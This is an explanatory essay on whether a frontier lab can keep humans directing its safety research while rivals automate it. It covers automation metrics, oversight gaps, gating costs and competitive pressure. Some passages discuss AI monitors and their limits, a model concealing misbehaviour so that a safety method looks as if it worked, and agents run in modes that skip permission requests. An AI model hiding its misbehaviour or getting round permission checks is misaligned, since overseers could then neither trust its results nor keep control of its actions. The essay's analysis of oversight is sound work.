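# Whether a lab can keep humans in charge of safety research while competitors fully automate it

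## What does it mean for humans to be in charge of safety research?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models in the world, do two broad kinds of research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, and to detect when they do not. People used to do nearly all of both, but AI systems now do a growing part. By May 2026 the Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, the lab that makes them, added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its rival OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the aims people intend, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

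Advocates of keeping humans in charge of safety research argue that an AI system that can hide its own misbehaviour is a poor judge of research meant to detect that misbehaviour. Others would let AI take over, and reply that safety research limited to the speed of human work cannot keep up with automated capabilities research.

For now, people remain in charge at Anthropic, according to the best outside account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models' capabilities and risks. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting human researchers, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development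 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), understood METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People direct the research today partly because AI is not yet good enough to replace them. A policy of human direction starts to constrain a lab only once AI is good enough, or seems to be, and competitors have stopped waiting for people to direct the work.

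### Four acts

Research involves four acts: choosing the question, doing the work, judging the result and approving its use. Approval might mean letting a new training method into the next model, or accepting a test as proof that a model is safe to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process slightly differently, into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing and running experiments are both part of doing the work, analysis is partly doing and partly judging, and approval comes after all four stages.

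In human-directed research, AI may do most of the work, but people choose the questions, understand the results and decide what to accept. In fully automated research, AI systems choose, carry out and judge the work, and no decision requires a person. Neither definition depends on how many hours of work machines do, so five researchers running a thousand AI agents can be doing human-directed research, as long as they still understand the results.

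An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much of the second act AI can take over while people keep the others. It addressed a real problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful thing a human did.

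The first act was clearly human-directed. The third is less clear, since people chose the scoring measure in advance and the agents then worked to score well on it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and nobody could have learned that from a score of 97%. A rubric written in advance covers only what people thought of in advance. It seems right to call safety research human-directed only if somebody also examines the results and works out whether they mean what the score suggests.

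Choosing the research question won't necessarily remain a human job either. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 better 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' advantage because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly and the judge was a Claude model, but the improvement between the two dates is still hard to dismiss.

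When AI systems perform all four acts on the research that produces their own successors, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. People use the term loosely. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a major input to better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the making of its successor on its own. The employee proposes telling them apart by asking who specifies the tasks. By that test, METR's findings are good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. Humans can still direct research even when there is a great deal of weak recursion.

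### How much AI does already

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The breakdown is modeled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to describe American jobs.

| Level | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
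| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy for lookups or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
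| 5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic adopted this scale for its R&D Automation Index, a prototype built from internal work records such as Slack messages and published on 17 September 2026. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic put more than 90% of the work it measured at level 3 or above and none at level 5, which leaves roughly two thirds at "collaborates". Level 5 covers all four acts in order, since the company described it as a system that identifies a problem, determines what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

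These numbers may be unreliable, because Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and Anthropic is assessing itself. The 26% also covers all research and development, so it can't show whether safety research is more or less automated than the rest. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the two separately.

Anthropic's use of computing power hints that AI drives a larger share of its safety research than of its capabilities research. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI was driving, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. AI therefore drove roughly twice as large a share of the safety computing as of the capabilities computing. The data cover only one week, and Anthropic warned that computing is an imperfect measure, since safety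 research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as a frontier training run. But if the hint is right, a lab that automated capabilities research and kept people directing safety research would be reversing the current pattern.

### Approval without understanding

From Level 4, saying that a person "supervises" the work is not enough to show that they are in charge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the supervising person to understand anything. Under that definition, someone who types a one-line request, sees that the tests pass and clicks to accept has supervised and approved the work. The paper calls approval without comprehension meaningless.

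Bodkin and colleagues collect some evidence that comprehension is slipping. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier, but that they now have no real choice except to have a second copy of the model read what the first one produced. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin provide firmer evidence than these two individuals' remarks. Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they were not much faster. These results may not apply to senior safety researchers, though, and Bodkin and colleagues note that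 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes any metric of what its staff understand.

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. A person therefore lacks oversight of a flawed experiment if they cannot see the flaw or have no power to stop the experiment.

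Chan and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much the lab could supply with its expertise, labour and tools. Oversight achieved is how much it does supply, which can fall well short of capacity if managers decide that reviewing costs too much. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

Automation both helps and hinders all of these. When AI writes the code, people have more time to check it. AI agents leave logs that human researchers wouldn't, and a lab can monitor agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't tolerate. But agents also produce far more work per hour for someone to review, their results may be harder to follow, and people who stop doing hands-on research may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes each decision matter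 more, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last. Chan and colleagues note that a lab can spend the time automation frees on capabilities instead of oversight.

According to Anthropic's figures, around 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system, which reviews activity afterward, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person, Mint reported. Fifty may be enough if the automated layers are good, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. The monitors are also there to catch agents doing something harmful. Judging whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion is a separate task that requires a person to understand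 the experiment.

Safety research probably needs more oversight than capabilities research does. When Claude rewrites training code to run faster, researchers can time the code and check that it still works correctly. They have no equivalent test for whether a new method has made a model more honest, and a model that conceals its misbehaviour will make the method look as if it worked. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities, and it is also the best reason for a lab to treat the two differently.

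### What a gate costs

A lab could automate its capabilities research and keep people directing its safety research. The result would depend on gating, a rule that training or release waits until specified safety work is finished.

With a gate, the lab slows down, because each new model has to wait for the people. Without one, it keeps its speed and its safety research falls behind its models. The lab could also keep people directing both kinds of research, and be slower in both. Invented numbers make the trade plainer. Say that the capabilities work for a new model takes three months when fully automated and eight under human direction, that the safety work for each model takes three months automated and six under human direction, and that the two run side by side. Over two years:

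| Policy | New models | Models whose safety work people have judged |
|---|---|---|
| Automate both | 8 | 0 |
| Automate capabilities; human-directed safety work gates each model | 4 | 4 |
| Automate capabilities; human-directed safety work gates nothing | 8 | 4 |
| Human direction of both | 3 | 3 |

Under a gate the time between models is whichever of the two jobs takes longer. This has an awkward consequence. If better AI halves the automated capabilities work to six weeks, a rival that also halves its automated safety work doubles its output, while the gated lab gains nothing at all, because it was already waiting for its safety researchers. The price of the gate rises as AI improves, unless AI also shortens the human-directed safety work by doing more of the labour inside it. Something of the kind is already visible. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot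 read code as fast as Claude writes it, and its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

Without a gate, the loss is less visible and arguably worse. By the end of the two years, the lab is using its eighth model while its safety researchers have only just finished studying the fourth. If the two models differ in ways that matter, the researchers' conclusions are already out of date.

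It also matters which step a gate holds back. A rule that delays only public release costs the lab sales but lets its automated research continue, because labs put new models to work internally first. The speed-up that METR measured came from models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reported. Bodkin and colleagues argue more generally that requirements tied to public deployment do not address the risks of automated research. To stop safety from falling behind inside the lab, a gate has to hold back the training of the next model or its use in research. Most gates proposed so far depend on technical findings, such as a test that shows a dangerous capability. A comprehension audit, an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible understand their research, would instead hold back the work until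 they do.

Safety research and capabilities research overlap. Work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can make models more capable as well as safer, as Hyperdimensional observes. A lab that keeps people directing all of this work will therefore slow some of its capabilities progress even with no gate, and a lab in a hurry will have an incentive to classify some safety research as something else.

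### What would make the policy stable

Here, a policy is stable if a lab does not gain by abandoning it while its rivals automate. Game theorists would call such a policy a best response to rivals who have automated. The gain is measured by whatever the lab cares about, which may include revenue, its place in the race and the safety of its models. A lab that thinks automated safety research would fail therefore has less to gain by switching. An expensive policy can still be stable if dropping it would cost the lab more, for example through a legal penalty or lost customers.

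A lab can keep an unstable policy for years if its leaders remain willing to accept the competitive disadvantage, but it can't count on their successors, or on the same leaders after a bad quarter, to do so. The policy may also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The *Hyperdimensional* post calls for humans to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but humans can remain in charge on paper long after they have lost actual control. As reviewers get more work to approve, they read it less closely, and then they start asking a model for summaries. The organisation chart stays the same and humans still sign the approvals, but the lab has moved most of the way to fully automated safety research and gained most of the speed.

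## How much research speed does human direction cost?

A lab that keeps people in charge of its research loses time whenever the work has to wait for them. How much time depends on the share of the work that only people may do and on how fast AI does the rest. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup from these two quantities. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that steps that have to run one after another limit how much extra processors can speed up a program.

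Let *u* be the share of a project's original working time that people must still put in themselves, and let *a* be how many times faster AI does everything else. The speed-up of the whole project is then

1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*a*)

If AI works 20 times as fast as people, a rival that lets AI do everything can finish a project in five days that would take people alone 100 working days. If people must still do 10% of the work, they need ten days and AI needs 4.5 for the rest, so the project takes 14.5 days, about 7 times as fast as with people alone. If people must do only 2%, it takes 6.9 days, about 14 times as fast.

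| Speed of AI on its share | Speed-up, fully automated | Speed-up, people do 2% | Speed-up, people do 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 times | 20 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

If humans do 10% of the work, the project can't go more than ten times as fast as it would with humans alone, however fast the AI is. A fully automated rival is faster than the lab by a factor of 1 + *u*(*a* − 1), where *u* is the human share of the work and *a* is the AI's speed relative to humans. This factor grows linearly with AI speed. At a 10% human share, it is 1.4 when AI works at five times human speed, 2.9 at twenty times and 10.9 at a hundred. To keep it below 1.5, the lab has to hold the human share under 2.6% at twenty times human speed and to about 0.5% at a hundred.

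The figure of twenty is only an illustration, and Anthropic offers scattered hints of the real value. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days. Claude was roughly ten times as fast, but this was one hand-picked job. Anthropic also refers to "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting". If AI works at twenty times human speed, research would go about 17 times as fast with a human share of 1%, and about 7 times as fast with a share of 9%. But direction-setting covers only choosing what to do, and people could easily take longer to understand and judge the results.

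The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. A lab with many projects can have agents working on one while people think about another, so its total output depends on whichever is slower. If AI works at twenty times human speed, people become the slower side only when their share of the work passes 1/(*a* + 1), or about 4.8%. Below that, human direction doesn't reduce the lab's total output, although each project still takes longer from start to finish. This delay matters most when one answer determines the next question, as it often does in research.

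Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that figure is right, a session without any waiting would run five times as fast. But the lab as a whole would gain less, because a researcher with six sessions open keeps five of them waiting while attending to the sixth.

A lab can also add people. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to the November instalment of *Research acceleration*, the lab's series of posts on how AI is changing its work. The increase came partly from hiring and partly from existing researchers moving over. More people can review more results in parallel, but they can't as easily share the job of deciding what a confusing result means.

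### Shrinking the human share

A cheaper way to reduce *u* is to have people check less of the work. Suppose choosing questions and approving results takes up 2 of the 10 percentage points, and checking the work in between takes up the other 8. If people check only a random quarter of that work, the human share falls to 4% and the speed-up rises from 6.9 to 11.4.

Sampling like this works well against common errors. If ten results are flawed, checking one in four at random has a 94% chance of catching at least one. If only one result is flawed, the chance is 25%. In safety research, that one result may be the one that matters, such as a mistaken finding that a model isn't hiding anything.

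Delegation means AI does the first round of checking and people see only what it flags. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, but Claude would have missed the rest too.

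An AI reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the AI whose work it reviews, so a second copy of a model is a weak check on whether the first has slanted its safety results. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the developers of the AI model of that name for scientific research and engineering, makes the related point that agents with the same assumptions may have the same blind spots, so running more of them adds attempts without widening the search.

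With batching, people review work at set times and agents carry on in between, so reviewers switch tasks less often and agents don't stop after every step. But agents working at twenty times human speed do twenty weeks of human work between weekly reviews, and all of it may depend on a mistake made on the first morning. The interval grew in the Atria Dawn team's own logs, where the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026 in a group of 22 participants. The team concedes that each human decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely. Many of its researchers also ran agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long runs would not stall.

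Each of these methods saves time by reducing what people know about the research. A lab could bring *u* close to zero by using all of them heavily, but people would then be approving work they didn't understand, and Bodkin and colleagues call such approval meaningless. A lab needs to know the smallest human share at which people still understand the work, which probably differs a lot between a faster training script and a new test for deception.

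### People and agents on the same problem

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people and agents worked on the same safety problem, and the agents closed 97% of the performance gap while the people closed 23%. This roughly fourfold difference doesn't measure speed, because the agents worked for 800 hours and the two researchers for only about 80, if each worked a forty-hour week. Per hour of work, the people closed more of the gap, though this comparison favors them because the first gains on a problem tend to come easiest. The agents' hours were also cheap, at about $22.50 each in computing, and many agents can work at once. The agents closed more of the gap by doing more work, which is a good approach when a score can separate the successes from the failures.

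A lab deciding whether to keep people in charge needs a different comparison, between agents working alone and the same agents with people directing them and checking their findings. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people contributed at the start, and a score then replaced their judgement. This was possible because the correct answers were known, which isn't the case when researchers are trying to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers. Even in this experiment, the total research time should include the time it took to discover that the result did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

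On some tasks, human direction would add almost nothing but delay. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These multiples measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast research proceeds. But timing the code and running the checks already show how well the task was done, so it is hard to see what a person would contribute by approving each step.

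Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step is more troubling for advocates of human direction. By April 2026, the best model made a better choice than the researcher in 64% of cases. If models did as well at ordinary moments, human direction would make the research worse as well as slower.

However, the test covered only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well and a model could at best match that choice, so the 64% is poor evidence about how often a lab should overrule its researchers.

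### The doubling at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 study is an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up a whole frontier lab. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that this estimate is very uncertain and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI.

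The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express reported that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

From the same scores, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times, according to a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. His estimate allows for Claude Mythos's much bigger training run, since bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and that its results range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic may have been catching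 up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Critics also point to growth in compute, the computing power a lab uses. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional replies that labs also need inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, for agents that write code, design experiments and generate training data. Frontier labs have expanded it enormously since METR's baseline period. On this view, some of what METR credits to better AI comes from spending more money on running it. This is a fair objection to treating the doubling as proof that AI is improving itself. It matters less for estimating how much human direction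 slows research, because a lab that keeps people in charge can buy the same compute and run the same agents.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely but is not enough to tell whether the factor is 1.4 or 2, and the 80% is a judgement that outsiders cannot check.

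OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, while Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

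Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. By October, the figure in informal Slack polls was about 12 times with the best internal model. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's extra output does not speed up the company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

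METR had good reason to be wary of polls. In its randomised trial of early 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust developers' own estimates.

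Kwa (2026) used output data instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa applied several economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. The result assumes that the code has not become worse or more verbose. Others at METR disagree with the result. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

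People were directing Anthropic's research throughout, so a lab can have METR's doubling while keeping them in charge. The speed lost to human direction is the further speed the lab would gain by removing them. Even if METR's doubling is exactly right, that further gain could be small or large.

How much speed a lab loses to human direction depends partly on how much of the work neither people nor AI can hurry, such as waiting for experiments to finish on scarce computers. Suppose this waiting takes 40% of the original working time, work reserved for people takes 10%, and AI does the remaining half twenty times as fast. The lab then moves about 1.9 times as fast as before, close to METR's estimate. Automating the human part as well would raise that only to 2.3, so human direction loses the lab less than a fifth of the available speed. If experiments instead take 10% of the time and people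 40%, the lab again moves 1.9 times as fast, but automating the human part would raise that to 6.9. Human direction then loses the lab more than 70% of the available speed.

Which lab resembles Anthropic depends on how much Anthropic's research has to wait for compute. METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, which points towards the case where human direction slows research more. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in this conclusion. In the September instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

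### What people still do

Human direction can slow research down but also help it succeed. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to the November post, the rate at which agents finished without any help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

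The rates vary widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for running and serving models. iXBT reported a rate of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. That low figure matters here because test environments are a large part of safety research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could account for part of the improvement.

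An AI agent's success on a task may not save the reviewer much time. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Agents' running time is even less informative. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Running time does limit how much attention humans can give each agent-workday. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising could give each one about 1.4 hours,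 and in practice researchers have other work to do.

OpenAI's researchers working on safety and on post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage, said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

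The Atria Dawn team analysed 769 task records, nearly all involving AI, from 56 participants. In decisions about methods and parameters, most often AI proposed an option and a person selected it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and in 93.4% of decisions about the goal or scope of the work.

The team also asked participants to recall the worst difficulty in each task. Among the 588 tasks with an answer, people got the work moving again in 76.0%, and agents recovered by themselves in 23.0%. People mostly helped by supplying context or clarifying what they wanted (35.2%) or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

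These records rely on memory, come from a single project and concern building a more capable model, not safety research. They also count decisions, but applying Amdahl's law requires the time each one took. Clarifying a request might take a minute and diagnosing a failed experiment two days. Still, the pattern is mildly encouraging for human direction. People kept nearly all the final decisions while doing little of the hands-on work, which suggests that a small human share of the work can include the choices that matter. A lab could also save some of their time without losing control. Better written instructions would reduce the need for clarification, but diagnosis requires the understanding that a lab wants its people to keep.

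A lab that removed people from its research today would probably go slower. Without help, agents fail at nearly two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so they would waste a lot of computing and build on their own errors. Human direction therefore probably slows research only a little now, and may even speed it up, but it is likely to become a drag as agents succeed at more tasks without help.

People disagree about how soon that will happen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He adds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied. Naam makes a good case against judging research automation directly from benchmark results. But OpenAI's own success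 rates at least doubled in seven months, and a lab planning for the next two years can't assume its researchers will stay indispensable for that long.

### Safety questions without a score

All of the clearest measurements above come from work that could be scored. The weak-to-strong problem had known answers, the training-code task was timed, and METR's index consists of benchmark results. OpenAI calculated its September success rates only on tasks whose outcome it could establish. The next-step test covered less tidy research, but it tested single decisions and relied on a Claude judge. The Atria Dawn records cover open-ended work but include no fully automated group for comparison. None of these studies compares human-directed with fully automated safety research on questions that no automatic score can settle, so any figure for how much human direction slows that research is an estimate.

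The estimate could be too low or too high for safety research. Judging takes up more of the work when there is no score, so the human share *u* should be larger than in capabilities research and the loss of speed greater. But speed only helps if the conclusions are right. Suppose a line of safety research has five steps, each relying on the one before, and human-directed work gets each step right 98% of the time and fully automated work 90%. All five steps are then right in 90% of human-directed cases and 59% of automated ones. If the human share is 2% and AI works at twenty times human speed, the human-directed lab produces sound results about 13 times as fast as people alone would, and the automated lab about 12 times as fast. If the human share is 10%, the human-directed lab is only about 6 times as fast, roughly half the automated lab's rate.

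These accuracy figures are invented, and models may turn out to be more accurate than the people who check them. The calculation also assumes that a wrong result only wastes work, but a lab that believes a false finding about safety may train or release a model because of it.

A proper test would give the same open safety questions to agents working alone and to agents directed by people, and would record the hours people spent. Outside experts would then judge the conclusions without knowing which group had reached them. They would also need to judge them again months later, since some methods look sound until somebody tries them on a larger model.

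## Does slower safety research cost a lab its competitive position?

Slower safety research harms a lab's competitive position only if it leads to other problems, such as a late model, less compute for capabilities research, or the loss of customers, investors or staff. In a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026 for its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also told investors that its success depends in large part on having the most capable models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. Together, these statements mean that caution could hurt the business.

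Anthropic also warned of the opposite danger, that its models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them, Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). The company expects this would make safety incidents, government intervention and reputational damage more likely, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A prospectus is a poor guide to which danger is greater, because lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company if shareholders sue later. They therefore have little reason to leave out a risk or say how likely it is.

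### When a model comes out late

Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This doesn't prove that a late release would weaken a lab's competitive position, because the figure includes revenue from existing customers who moved from an older Claude model to a newer one. If the new model had come out two months later, many of these customers might have kept paying for the old one. The effect of a delay depends on how many customers switch to a rival while they wait.

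Some customers switch quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models, which anyone can download, handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending on the platform, presumably because customers moved their cheap, high-volume work and kept paying for Claude on harder jobs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a piece of investor research, estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs will last longer. Many companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it would take more than choosing another model. Anthropic is more exposed to losing its largest customers, since two business clients bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s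 Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

A lasting slowdown also eventually sets a lab back much more than a single delay. If a lab pauses for six weeks and then returns to its old speed, it stays six weeks behind where it would have been. If human direction instead slows its progress by 10%, it is about five weeks behind after one year, ten weeks after two and six months after five. The 10% would probably grow too, because the lab loses more progress while waiting for people as AI gets faster. Customers who would tolerate a six-week gap might leave if it grew to six months.

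### Compute, investors and staff

Safety work competes with capabilities research for compute. Liu reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that OpenAI estimates monitoring its models takes about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That is a substantial amount, but it goes to automated monitoring, whereas human-directed safety research needs people's attention more than compute. All of Anthropic's safety work used only about 6% of its research compute in the week it sampled. Keeping people in charge should therefore take little compute away from capabilities research.

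A lab that pauses training still has to pay for its computers. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, Financial Express reported. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out. However, a pause wastes less if the lab is short of computers, because it can use some of the idled ones to serve customers. OpenAI was so short of capacity in September that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

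Investors are harder to satisfy. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. According to Liu, some shareholders were disappointed that the company was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September after the heads of several labs called for slower development. But investors were reacting to the prospect of a slowdown across the industry, so the fall is weak evidence of how they would treat one careful lab among faster rivals.

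Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they have little power to make the company go faster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic could therefore withstand a year of investor discontent, but its computing commitments are several times larger than these reserves, and it will eventually need either fast growth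 or more money from investors.

There is less evidence about staff. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave a lab that slows down, especially if it gives them different work. UA.News reported that Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related teams and is moving more than 100 other employees. How many of them stay will help show whether such moves drive people away. But a lab can also lose people by moving too fast for them. In the most prominent resignation of 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

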